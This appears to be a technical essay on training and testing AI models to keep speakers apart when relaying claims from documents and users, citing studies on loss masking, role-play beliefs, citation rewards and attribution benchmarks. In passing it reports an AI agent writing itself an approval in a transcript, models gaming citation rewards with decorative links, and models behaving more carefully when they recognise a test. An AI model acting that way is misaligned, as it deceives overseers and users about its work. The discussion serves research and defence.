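In conversations, the role labels show who is speaking, and a second device decides whose words the model learns to write. During fine-tuning, the model reads an example from left to right and gives a probability to each next token. The *loss* is a number that measures how badly it predicted, and training adjusts the model to make that number smaller. A *loss mask* includes some tokens in the calculation and leaves out others:

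loss = − Σ *m*ₜ · ln *p*ₜ / Σ *m*ₜ

Here *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave the token at position *t*. The mask *m*ₜ is usually 1 for tokens in the assistant's turns and 0 for everything else.

Suppose an example contains the question "Can I drive?", the leaflet's sentence "Do not drive", and the answer *The leaflet warns, "Do not drive."* The probabilities in this table are made up, and each word counts as one token.

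| Token | Label | Mask | Probability | Contribution to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "drive" in the question | User | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "drive" in the leaflet | Tool | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "warns" | Assistant | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| Opening quotation mark | Assistant | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "Do" | Assistant | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| "not" | Assistant | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| "drive" in the answer | Assistant | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
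| Marker that ends the turn | Assistant | 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The word "drive" appears three times, but the model learns to write it only from the third. The mask doesn't hide the other two, so the model still reads the question and the leaflet and learns which answer should follow them.

The quoted words get the same loss mask as the assistant's own advice would, so training teaches the model to write "Do not drive" after *The leaflet warns* and a quotation mark. Only those introductory words show whose warning it is. If an example omits them and contains only "Do not drive", training makes the model more likely to give the manufacturer's warning as its own statement.

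In this example, the model learns little from the quoted words because it can copy them from the leaflet, but it learns more about how to introduce a quotation and when to end it. If the developer had removed the leaflet to save space, the same words would be hard to predict, and training would push the model to produce a manufacturer's warning that wasn't in its input. Examples like that may teach a model to invent quotations, so developers should keep the source in the example whenever the answer quotes it.

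A developer can also set the mask to 0 for the quoted words themselves. This makes sense if ordinary software will insert the quotation, as in Yeung's design, because the model then has to write only the reference. If the model has to write out the quotation, it has to be trained on those words.

According to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), OpenAI's fine-tuning service computes the training loss only on the assistant's tokens, while the paper's own experiments also included the system's and user's tokens. When Slocum and colleagues taught models false facts through chats, the chats worked as well as documents if the user's turns were unmasked, but masking those turns weakened the resulting belief. Masking the user's turns should therefore reduce how much a model absorbs from users' claims. It also avoids training the model to write users' messages.

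The marker that ends the assistant's turn should stay in the loss, as it did in the training by Wu and colleagues, because a model that hasn't learned to stop may go on to write the user's next message. Saved transcripts also need checking for user messages that the model wrote. If a developer fine-tunes on a conversation in which Claude Code wrote itself an approval, the mask will leave the invented approval in the loss because it has the assistant label, and the model will be trained to produce it.

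### Whether a model believes what it voices

Practice at writing other people's words might change the model's own beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this with historical characters. A model playing Charles Darwin, for example, will say that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, and they checked whether the model also begins to represent that claim internally as true.

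The researchers used ten historical figures and five general character types from different periods. For each, they used 120 claims that the character would have believed but that are false today. To read the model's internal state, they trained a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to separate true statements from false ones. They scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also presented one of the false claims as the model's own statement and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They then asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

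| What Llama 3.3 70B learned from | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow harmful data | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After 300 answers in character, the model claimed the character's identity in 98% of its replies, but it usually gave up the character's false claims as soon as someone questioned them. *Character training*, which trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on the character's reflections about itself, made the model far more committed to those claims. The bottom row is a comparison from *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly in general. The figures in that row come from different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities, so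 they show only roughly how deep a change can go.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may be measuring something close to truth, such as how well a statement fits its context. After the first two kinds of training, the models still had the character's instructions during the test. That makes the 14% more reassuring, because the model backed down even while it was supposed to be Darwin.

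This seems to conflict with the results from Wu and colleagues, whose models were also trained on only a few hundred replies. The beliefs trained into these models kept 44% to 88% of their strength when the researchers changed or removed the role the models had played in training. On factual questions that both could answer, models trained to believe they were incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained to believe the opposite. Earlier training may explain the difference. It includes a great deal of physics that contradicts the aether, but no comparable body of facts about whether the model is capable. If so, quoting Larkfield on blood pressure would be less risky for an assistant than being trained on hundreds of replies in Larkfield's cheerful first person.

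Training a model to assert the opposite of what it believes can harm the model even if it keeps its original belief. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire et al., 2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent news events. In one version of the data, the model that wrote the training answers was told to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. In the other, it was given a coherent story in which the outcome was true. The researchers removed the instructions and the story before training, so Qwen learned the answers as plain statements.

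For 11 of the 12 events, the data written under orders led to more harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated questions. The effect was stronger the more the model still represented the true outcome as true, with a correlation of 0.96 on one of the two tests. In a separate test with wrong answers to maths problems, harmful or deceptive answers rose from 4% to over 60% as the maths became more absurd. Nothing in the false-news datasets looked harmful, so the usual filters would have caught little of them. A safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%.

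The result from Villegas-Suarez and colleagues gives a developer another reason to attribute claims, although they didn't test attributed ones. If a model has learned that hibiscus tea is no substitute for tablets, an example in which it writes "This tea replaces your tablets" trains it to say something it represents as false. "Larkfield says that this tea replaces your tablets" would be true if the company said so, and the model could learn it without that conflict.

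Developers should also include the user's request in every training example of role-play or devil's advocacy, because the request is what makes the false statements legitimate. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on chats that opened with false claims and an instruction to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction for the test, the model didn't treat the claims as true. The same instruction was less effective at preventing false beliefs when placed at the top of ordinary documents, so the effect seems to depend on the model treating its replies as a performance.

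Such an instruction limits when a behaviour appears but doesn't erase it. *Inoculation prompting* uses the same idea deliberately. Developers who must train on bad examples add a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour, then remove it after training. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained this way on insecure code rarely misbehaved under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and even "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. A model that has learned to voice Larkfield's claims only when somebody asks for an advertisement could also slip into advertising when a question merely sounds like an advertisement.

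### Teaching a model to prefer its own voice

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Preference training can also train it to avoid bad ones, which is useful when two answers contain the same facts and differ only in who seems to be speaking.

In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) fixed a speaker error that their training had caused. They wanted to train a model to stop siding with users in personal conflicts. For each user's story, a frozen copy of the model listed the other people affected, such as a sister or a colleague. The model being trained then wrote ten possible replies, some from those people's points of view. The frozen copy judged whether each person, including the user, would find each reply acceptable. A reply judged acceptable to everyone counted as better than one that was not.

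This made the model much less eager to agree with users, but it sometimes answered as a character in the story. If a user asked whether she could skip her sister's wedding, such a model might reply, as the sister, that it felt hurt. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this *role confusion*, and they suspect that it came from the formula they used for training:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log π(*w*)/π₀(*w*) − log π(*l*)/π₀(*l*) ] ) − (α/|*w*|) · log π(*w*)

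In this formula, *w* is the preferred reply and *l* the rejected one. The model being trained gives a reply the probability π, and a frozen copy from before the training gives it π₀. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. The first term gets smaller when the model favours *w* over *l* more than the frozen copy does. The second term makes the exact wording of the preferred reply more likely, and is weighted by α and adjusted for the reply's length |*w*|.

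The second term probably caused the role confusion. If a preferred reply gave sensible criticism in the sister's voice, the term trained the model to copy the voice along with the criticism. Role confusion rose with α, which fits this explanation. With α at 0, only 0.6% of replies showed role confusion, but the model endorsed what users had done in 80% of the replies that took a clear position, compared with 53% for human advisers. At 0.5, role confusion was 1.8% and endorsement 57%. At 0.8, role confusion reached 12.9%, and the model endorsed users much less often than human advisers did. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose 0.5 and then removed as much of the remaining confusion as they could.

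For this repair, the trained model wrote a new set of replies to each story. The frozen copy sorted them into replies from an assistant addressing the user and replies from somebody in the story. One more round of preference training used the assistant's replies as the preferred ones. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on 1,000 new prompts of each type.

| Prompts | Role confusion before the repair | After |
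|---|---|---|
| Open-ended requests for advice | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| Statements of intent to cause harm | 26.7% | 4.9% |

A different model, GPT-5-mini, judged these results, so the improvement doesn't just reflect the frozen copy's own judgments. Nobody had to label replies by hand. But nearly one in twenty replies to the harmful statements was still in the wrong voice.

The task was also easier than most questions about attribution. "You hurt my feelings" obviously comes from someone other than an assistant, but "Drowsiness is most common in the first three days" sounds like an assistant whether or not the reply should have credited the leaflet. To sort replies to the hay fever question, the frozen model would need to be given the leaflet and a narrower question, such as which claims in the reply come from the leaflet without naming it. It would still miss any error it tends to make itself,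 so people should check a sample of its decisions.

One round of repair may not hold in every conversation. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that training ties models only loosely to the assistant's character. In three open models, coding and how-to questions kept the model in that character, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature drew it away. The repair therefore most needs to work for someone who describes a painful quarrel over several messages. The 1,000-prompt tests measured only single replies, so a developer should add longer conversations to both the training data and the checks.

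### Rewarding quotations and citations

Quotations and links are easier to check automatically than voice. A program can search the source for a quoted sentence and reward the model if the sentence is there, so the model can be trained on far more answers than people could read.

In *Verifiable by Design* (2024), Zhang and colleagues introduced Quote-Tuning, a method that scores an answer by how much of it appears word for word in a trusted collection such as Wikipedia. They had a model write several answers to each question, paired higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones, and used the pairs for preference training. The trained models reproduced up to 130% more text from the collection than the original models did, with no drop in answer quality.

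This reward does little to teach a model to keep speakers apart, because an answer that copies a sentence from Wikipedia without quotation marks scores about as well as one that quotes the sentence and names the source. The method makes answers easier to verify for someone with the right search tool, but to a reader without it, the copied sentence looks like the assistant's own statement.

SelfCite, a method that Chuang and colleagues published in 2025, rewards links instead. For each sentence in an answer, it removes the cited passages from the model's input and measures how much less likely the sentence becomes. If the passages were necessary, the probability should fall. It then keeps only the cited passages and removes everything else. If they were sufficient, the probability should hold up. Adding the two measurements cancels the probability with the full input, which leaves a simple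 reward:

reward = log *p*(sentence | only the cited passages) − log *p*(sentence | everything except them)

If "drowsiness is most common in the first three days" has a probability of 0.20 with only the cited leaflet and 0.02 without it, the reward is ln 10, or about 2.3. If the answer cites Larkfield's page instead, removing that page leaves the leaflet in place, and the reward is negative. The reward comes from the model's own probabilities, so the method needs no human labels. On LongBench-Cite, a set of questions about long documents, the method raised a combined score for citation accuracy and completeness by up to 5.3 points.

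A model will learn to exploit anything its reward doesn't measure. Under Quote-Tuning's reward, a page copied from Wikipedia would score highest. Under SelfCite's, citing more text is a reliable way to score well, because the whole source always contains whatever the sentence needs. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues limited how much text an answer could cite and balanced the length of the citations in the preferred and rejected answers.

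Decorative links are harder to prevent. If a reward measures the share of sentences with a supporting link, a model can raise its score by adding sentences that are easy to support. "Larkfield sells hibiscus tea" and "The tea comes from a plant" would both earn a link, while the sentence about tablets stayed unsupported. Human judges are a weak safeguard, since Ding and colleagues found that even random citations made people trust an answer more. A model trained on such judges' preferences learns to add links whether or not they support anything.

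Neither reward depends on whether the answer names the right speaker. "Nutritionists confirm that hibiscus may lower blood pressure" could score well with a link to Hale's remark. A better reward would first identify the claims that the user might act on, then check each for the right speaker and a supporting passage. It would give no points for links elsewhere in the answer and subtract points for quotations that repeat what the assistant has already paraphrased. The penalty should be larger for a wrong name than for a missing one, because a reader who sees no name may at least wonder where the claim came from.

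Even a sensible reward can overcorrect a model if training continues for too long. The preference training by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduced the model's endorsement of users from 83% after one round to 70% after two and 45% after three. The human rate was a little above 50%, so a fourth round would probably have made the model criticise people too readily. A model rewarded for attribution could similarly start attributing common knowledge unnecessarily, such as by crediting a textbook for the boiling point of water.

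### A recipe for matched examples

If every good answer in the training data contains "he says", a model may learn to write "he says" everywhere instead of learning to distinguish its own statements from those it relays. The training examples therefore need to come in matched groups, where the claim stays the same and only the speaker or the user's request changes.

Take the claim that a lease makes the tenant responsible for the boiler.

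| Where the claim appears | What the tenant asks | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her landlord's email, which she has pasted | What does he say? | "He says your lease makes you responsible for the boiler." | "Your lease makes you responsible for the boiler." |
| The same email | Is he right? | "I can't tell from his email. The repairs clause in your lease would settle it." | "He says your lease makes you responsible for the boiler." |
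| The lease itself | What does my lease say about the boiler? | "Your lease makes you responsible for the boiler." | "He says your lease makes you responsible for the boiler." |
| Her own earlier message | Where did you get that about my lease? | "You told me that your lease makes you responsible for the boiler." | "He says your lease makes you responsible for the boiler." |
| The assistant's earlier answer, based on the email | Where did you get that about my lease? | "From your landlord's email. I haven't seen the lease." | "You told me that your lease makes you responsible for the boiler." |

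Every rejected answer in this table is the preferred answer in another row, so the model can't do well by learning that some sentences are good and others bad. The right choice depends on who made the claim and what the user wants to know. The last two rows even contain the same question.

The two answers in a pair should also be as similar as possible. Suppose the tenant pastes in both the landlord's email and the lease, in which clause 8 contradicts him, and asks whether she has to pay. The preferred answer might be:

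> Your landlord says the boiler is your responsibility, but clause 8 of your lease makes him responsible for repairs. I wouldn't pay yet.

And the rejected answer:

> The boiler is your responsibility, but your landlord says clause 8 of your lease makes him responsible for repairs. I wouldn't pay yet.

The two answers give the same advice in the same words and differ only in where "your landlord says" appears. Its position in the second answer presents the landlord's demand as a fact and credits him with the argument against it. If the rejected answer were also shorter or ruder, the model could learn to prefer long or polite answers without learning anything about speakers. Ackerman and Panickssery found that a model readily uses length as a clue when it tries to recognise its own writing.

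With pairs this similar, a developer can probably keep α low. The term it weights makes the whole preferred answer more likely, which would mostly strengthen words that both answers share and risks role confusion. If the model doesn't yet write answers like these, the developer should first do some ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred ones, keeping the email and the lease in the examples but excluding them from the loss.

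The data also has to show that attributing a claim doesn't imply doubting it. If landlords are wrong in every example, the model may learn that landlords are wrong, or that "he says" introduces a falsehood. The landlord should be right in about half the groups, and the tenant should sometimes be mistaken. The same applies to companies, governments and the assistant's own earlier answers. Some groups should contain claims that need no attribution, such as the boiling point of water, with a needless "according to" in the rejected answer.

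A model can draft these groups quickly by changing the names, documents and subjects, but a person should read enough of them to catch pairs in which the rejected answer is fine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for each type of conversation, a reasonable size for a first attempt, though attribution may need more because it is harder to recognise than a change of voice. The developer should also leave at least one kind of source, such as medicine leaflets, out of the training data. If the model then credits the hay fever warning to its manufacturer, what it learned extends beyond the landlord examples.

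## Testing whether the assistant keeps speakers apart

A model might credit one leaflet's warning correctly by luck, so a developer has to check many answers. For each answer, the developer needs the exact text the model received and the reply as the user saw it, including any links and source cards. Without the text the model received, the developer can't tell whether "Drowsiness is most common in the first three days" came from the leaflet or from the assistant's general knowledge.

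### Labelling each claim twice

Suppose a woman finds a green spot on her loaf. She gives an assistant a page from Hollins, an invented bakery chain, which says that bread is safe once you cut off the mould. She adds a message from her flatmate, who ate a slice yesterday, and asks whether she can eat the rest. The usual advice is to throw the loaf away, because mould can spread unseen through soft food. The assistant replies: "The loaf is safe once you cut off the mould. Hollins recommends freezing half of it. As you said, you ate a slice yesterday. I'd toast the rest."

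The tester splits this reply into individual claims and labels each one with a true origin and a presented origin. The true origin is whoever the claim came from, according to the record. The presented origin is whoever an ordinary reader would think was making the claim.

| Claim | True origin | Presented origin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loaf is safe without the mould | Hollins | The assistant | Unattributed relay |
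| Freeze half of it | The assistant | Hollins | False attribution |
| Somebody ate a slice yesterday | The flatmate, about herself | The user, about herself | False attribution |
| Toast the rest | The assistant | The assistant | Correct |

The last row counts as correct only because the assistant presents its own advice as its own. Toasting doesn't make mouldy bread safe, so the tester has to score truth separately.

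Different people should assign the two labels. Someone who already knows that a claim came from Hollins can easily think a sentence credits Hollins even when it doesn't include the name. The person who labels the presented origin should see only the reply and be free to answer "unclear".

Splitting answers into claims also needs care. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) had a model do this under four rules: each claim had to appear in the answer, state one fact, make sense on its own, and be about the world rather than a source. The last rule suits a test of facts, but here it could turn "Hollins says the loaf is safe" into "The loaf is safe" and remove the attribution the tester wants to check, so each claim should keep its speaker. In a check of 100 answers, the model got 24 of 1,379 claims wrong but missed 273 facts, so someone should also look for what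 the model left out.

When a claim does name a source, it is also useful to label whether the sentence endorses the claim. *FactAppeal* (2025), a labelling scheme for news articles, separates sentences that only report someone's words from sentences that use the speaker's authority as a reason to believe a claim. "Hollins says the loaf is safe" only reports the claim. "The loaf is safe, as Hollins's food scientists have explained" also endorses it, but a tester who only looks for a name would score the two alike. The scheme also records whether the text names the source, which would catch phrases such as "experts say".

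The tester should decide which claims taken from sources need a named attribution before seeing how the assistant worded them, because it is tempting to excuse an omission afterwards. The tester then counts each kind of error separately, such as claims credited to the wrong source and words wrongly credited to the user.

### Quotations, hedges and a follow-up question

A program can check direct quotations by searching the source for the text between quotation marks, ignoring differences in spacing and punctuation style. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the program has to find both parts in the right order. ChatGPT's version of Trudeau's remark about the trade war would have failed this check. The program should also look for runs of, say, eight or more words that appear in both the answer and a source but aren't in quotation marks in the answer.

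A match proves only that the words are in the document, so a person still has to check that the answer attributes them to the right speaker.

Hedges are harder to check, because searching for words such as "may" misses many changes in certainty. Belem and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini the original sentence and the rewritten one without saying which was which, and asked which sounded more certain. They then asked again with the order swapped, and counted the pair as a tie if the model picked one sentence the first time and the other the second time. A developer can do the same with each relayed claim, but should count increases and decreases in certainty separately, because they would cancel out in an average.

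After the assistant answers, the tester can pick one claim and ask, "Is that your view or the document's?" If the assistant replies that a claim about mould, for example, came from Hollins, it could identify the speaker but left the name out of its answer, and better instructions about wording may be enough to fix that. If it replies that the view is its own, it has lost track of the speaker or adopted the claim. A correct reply doesn't prove that the assistant kept track of the speaker while writing the answer, because it can reread the document before replying.

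The tester should ask the same question about the assistant's own advice and about things the user said. Otherwise an assistant could get full marks by always answering "the document's". Asking in a copy of the conversation is also safer, because the question may make the assistant more careful from then on.

### Controlled tests with documents

Real conversations show how often errors occur but rarely why. To find a cause, a developer can change one thing at a time. For example, she can put the sentence "Bread is safe once you cut off the mould" on a bakery's website, in a leaflet from a food safety agency and in an anonymous forum post, then test each document with the questions "What does this say about mould?" and "Can I eat this loaf?" To these six versions she can add a seventh, which asks the second question without any document.

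If the assistant tells her to throw the loaf away in the seventh version but calls it safe after reading the bakery's website, the website has changed what the assistant says in its own voice. When she asks only what the page says, "Hollins says it's safe" is a good answer. When she wants advice, the assistant should mention that the document conflicts with the usual guidance, and it may reasonably give the agency's leaflet more weight than the forum post. Each version needs several runs because answers vary. The test should also include accurate documents, because otherwise an assistant that distrusts everything would score well.

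A one-sided claim, such as "Hollins bread stays fresh longer than any other loaf", needs a slightly different comparison. The assistant probably can't say whether it is true, so the tester compares an answer based on the bakery's website with one based on an independent test of several brands. Only the independent test gives the assistant much reason to recommend the loaf in its own voice.

The assistant has an advantage with mouldy bread because it already knows something about the subject. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) removed that advantage by using invented facts. In one scenario, several web pages agree that Veramoor, which doesn't exist, was founded in 1204, but they all depend on one forum post whose anonymous author admits to guessing. There were 100 such scenarios, and 96 of them had a matched control in which at least two independent records supported the claim. An assistant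 should state the date as established fact only in the control. These are the results for five of the 12 models.

| Model | Stated the weakly sourced claim as fact | Stated the well-sourced claim as fact | Difference on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 71 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 79 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 92 points |
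| o3 | 5% | 100% | 95 points |

A test with only weak sources would rank Sonnet above o3. But Sonnet also held back on about a fifth of the well-supported claims, so o3 was better at telling well-supported claims from weakly supported ones.

Sonnet's perfect score on weak sources depended on how the researchers had written them. When Jiao and colleagues gave every page the same neutral style and changed only which page cited which, Sonnet stated as fact most of the claims that traced back to a single source. In the earlier test, it had reacted to the tone of the forum posts, not to every page's reliance on one of them. A developer should therefore vary a source's tone separately from its reliability.

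The whole system needs testing as well as the model. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the claim's weak origin in 97 of 100 scenarios. But when the next step in the system received only GPT-4o's written summary, 76 of 100 answers described the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict to the summary cut that to 3.

### Long conversations and several speakers

An assistant that passes a test early in a conversation may fail it later. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a study in which the same false statement was repeated throughout one conversation. The seven models affirmed it in between 0.08% and 12.3% of their responses. Some switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, so it is better to ask at several points than only once at the end, which could easily give a tester the wrong impression.

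Long research tasks add sources as well as turns. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) varied the limit on two models' tool calls from 2 to 150. At the highest limit, the share of cited claims that matched their sources had fallen from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and stayed on topic, so checking only the links would have missed these errors.

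To test the assistant with several speakers, the tester can write a conversation about a broken boiler in which the landlord's email blames the tenant, the plumber's report blames a worn valve, and the tenant says the boiler never worked properly. After 20 messages about other things, the tester asks the assistant to summarise who said what. In another version, the landlord blames the valve and the plumber blames the tenant. A model that guesses from what landlords usually say will get one of the two versions wrong. If the harness shortens old messages to save space, the tester should ask for the summary both before and after they are shortened.

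### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester labels 200 answers, each containing three source-based claims that need attribution and two of the assistant's own claims. This gives 600 source-based claims and 400 of the assistant's own.

| Error | Errors | Rate | 95% interval if claims were independent | 95% interval allowing for clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-based claim without an attribution | 54 of 600 | 9% | 6.7–11.3% | 6.1–11.9% |
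| Own claim credited to a source | 20 of 400 | 5% | 2.9–7.1% | 2.6–7.4% |

The intervals show how far chance alone could have moved each rate. The narrower ones treat every claim as a separate piece of evidence, but errors tend to come in groups. In the test of document questions by Hagar and colleagues, Gemini's faulty answers contained four unsupported statements on average, and NotebookLM's contained three. The wider intervals allow for this with the following formula:

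*p* ± 1.96 · √( *D* · *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* ), where *D* = 1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ*

Here *p* is the error rate, *n* the number of claims and *m* the number of claims per answer. The correlation *ρ* measures how much an error in one claim raises the chance of another in the same answer. With three claims per answer and a correlation of 0.3, *D* is 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, so the 600 claims give as much information as 600 / 1.6 = 375 independent ones. If the next version of the assistant had an error rate of 7% instead of 9% on a test of the same size, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Labelling more answers would make the estimate more precise than labelling more claims from the same answers.

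Adding the two kinds of error together gives a score that depends on the mix of claims. In this test, it is 74 errors in 1,000 claims, or 7.4%. Suppose another test, about documents, contains 950 claims from sources and only 50 of the assistant's own. At the same error rates, the assistant makes about 88 errors, or 8.8%. If it instead credited every claim to a source, and picked the right source whenever there was one, its score would improve to 50 errors, or 5%, even though it would credit all its own claims to somebody else.

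In the original mix, attributing every claim to a source would cause 400 errors, so the problem would be visible in the overall score. But if *s* is the share of source-based claims, attributing everything gives a lower overall error rate than misattributing 9% of source-based claims and 5% of the assistant's own whenever 1 − *s* < 0.09*s* + 0.05(1 − *s*), or when *s* is above about 91%. Separate error rates would show the problem in any mix, since they would be 0% for source-based claims and 100% for the assistant's own.

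### What existing tests measure

Published tests mostly check whether a source supports a claim. They follow the 2021 "attributable to identified sources" standard, which passes a supported sentence even if the sentence doesn't name its source. ROUGE scores, a cruder measure described in the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), count how much wording an answer shares with its evidence. They therefore reward unmarked copying, as does Quote-Tuning.

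Current citation tests can push an assistant to attribute everything. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) instructs a judging model to check whether a sentence makes a concrete factual claim or comparison that should have a citation, and to score it 0 if the citation is missing. An assistant that compares two sources and draws its own conclusion could therefore lose points for not citing anyone.

Onweller and colleagues tested whether the links cited by 14 models worked, whether the linked pages were on topic, and whether they supported the claims. For models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The test counts a citation at the end of a passage as also covering the uncited sentences before it. If an assistant gives its own advice and then cites Hollins, the test attributes the advice to Hollins and will probably mark it as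 unsupported. There is a problem with the sentence, but a developer might look for a better source when the assistant only needed to use "I" to show that the advice was its own.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied research systems in which several agents search, take notes and write a report. For each faulty sentence, they recorded whether an agent had invented something, relied on notes without a citation, dropped the citations or kept too few of them, and then traced the error to the agent that introduced it. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were inventions, and the rest were citation mistakes. This method would still pass an answer that links to the right source but names the wrong speaker.

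The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested something closer to attribution in March 2025. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, its researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers and ran 1,600 queries asking eight AI search tools for each article's headline, publisher, date and address. The tools often guessed when they should have declined, and the paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. They also invented links and cited copies of articles on other sites. An ordinary Google search found every article within its first three results, so the task was reasonable. But each query asked for the publisher, so the test can't show whether the tools would name one without being asked. The broadcasters' study is closer to what a developer needs, because it counted opinions that an assistant had credited to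 the wrong party.

The largest of these audits concerns Google's AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues collected summaries for trending searches in March and April 2026 and checked 98,020 claims against the pages each summary cited. They found no clear support for 11.0%. Of all the claims, 7.0% appeared on none of the cited pages, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and the cited pages conflicted on 1.4%.

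The true figure may be lower. The researchers didn't read cited posts and videos on social media, and if all of them had supported the claims, the rate would have fallen to about 5.3%. Some weather pages had also changed by the time the software read them.

Other audits of the same product report much higher failure rates, partly because they count whole answers instead of individual claims. The Decoder reports an audit in which the linked pages didn't fully support 56% of correct answers. That can be consistent with one in nine claims being unsupported, because a summary contains about 13 claims on average and fails if any one of them is unsupported. In the data from Xu and colleagues, the cited pages supported every claim in only 41.9% of summaries, so 58% had at least one unsupported claim.

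The results on health are harder to reconcile. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. The questions in this study were longer and more medical than the trending searches in the other, where only 74 health searches had produced a summary. One test accepted support from any page that the summary cited, while the other looked only at the pages attached to the statement. Neither test checks who seems to be speaking, but the stricter one is closer to what a reader does when she opens the link next to a sentence.

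### Whether a model can report a false belief

To relay a claim it thinks is false, an assistant has to separate whether the claim is true from whether somebody believes it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark called KaBLE to test this. One of its tasks gives the model a statement such as "I believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis", followed by the question "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis?" The answer is yes, whether or not the belief is correct.

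The published version of the study covered 24 models and 13,000 questions. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, because they tended to correct the user. When the belief was somebody else's, as in "Mary believes that", their accuracy fell by only 1.6%. An assistant helping a tenant might therefore have more trouble reporting the tenant's mistaken beliefs than the landlord's.

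A retest on newer models suggests that they mostly misunderstand the task. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested ten open-weight models on 18 ways of expressing a belief. Accuracy was lower for false claims than for true ones, by 28 percentage points with "I believe" and by 50 with "I vaguely remember". For four common expressions of belief, the models correctly acknowledged 48.3% of false beliefs. Telling them not to check the facts raised this to 80.7%, while telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%.

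The test included no closed models, so it provides little evidence about the current versions of ChatGPT or Claude. It is also a weak test of attribution because the correct answer is always "yes", so a model that agrees with everything gets full marks. A developer who adapts the task should add questions about beliefs that the user never expressed. The results also affect how to score the follow-up question about the loaf. When asked who thinks the bread is safe, a model may reply that the bread isn't safe. The tester should count that as a failure to answer, not as naming the wrong speaker.

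### How far to trust the judges

People's labels are useful for checking a model judge only if the people agree with one another. How much they agree depends a good deal on what they are judging. In this table, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Source | What people judged | Agreement between people | How the model judge did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Whether cited pages support a claim | 0.94 | Matched the final human label in 98 of 100 cases |
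| Hirsch and colleagues | Which citation error a sentence contains | 0.71 | Matched the final human label in 76% of cases |
| Belem and colleagues | Which of two texts sounds more certain | About 0.25 | Closer to the average human view than a typical person was |

Nobody seems to have published such a figure for presented origin. Labelling it means judging how a sentence sounds, so people will probably agree less about it than about whether a page supports a claim. A developer should first have at least two people label the same 50 to 100 answers. If they often disagree about who is speaking, the labelling rules or the answers themselves may be unclear. If the answers are unclear, users will have the same trouble.

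A judge's mistakes can lean in one direction instead of cancelling out. Agnoli and colleagues compared their software's judgments with people's on whether a source supported each of 100 statements, and the two disagreed on 19. In 16 of those cases, people thought the source did and the software thought it didn't. The researchers therefore corrected their overall result for the software's errors.

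The same correction can change the invented example considerably. Suppose the 9% came from a model judge, and a comparison with human judgments showed that the judge catches 80% of real errors but also flags 4% of the claims that are fine. The true rate *t* then satisfies 0.09 = 0.80*t* + 0.04(1 − *t*), which gives about 6.6%. Because most claims are fine, even this low false-alarm rate means that roughly four in ten of the flagged claims would be false alarms.

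The assistant can also distort the results by recognising the test and naming its sources more carefully than it does for ordinary users. Invented places and planted errors make a controlled test precise, but they also make it look artificial. Jiao and colleagues screened their scenarios for pages that revealed the setup. A developer can go further by taking documents and questions from real use, with the users' permission, and changing only one claim in each.

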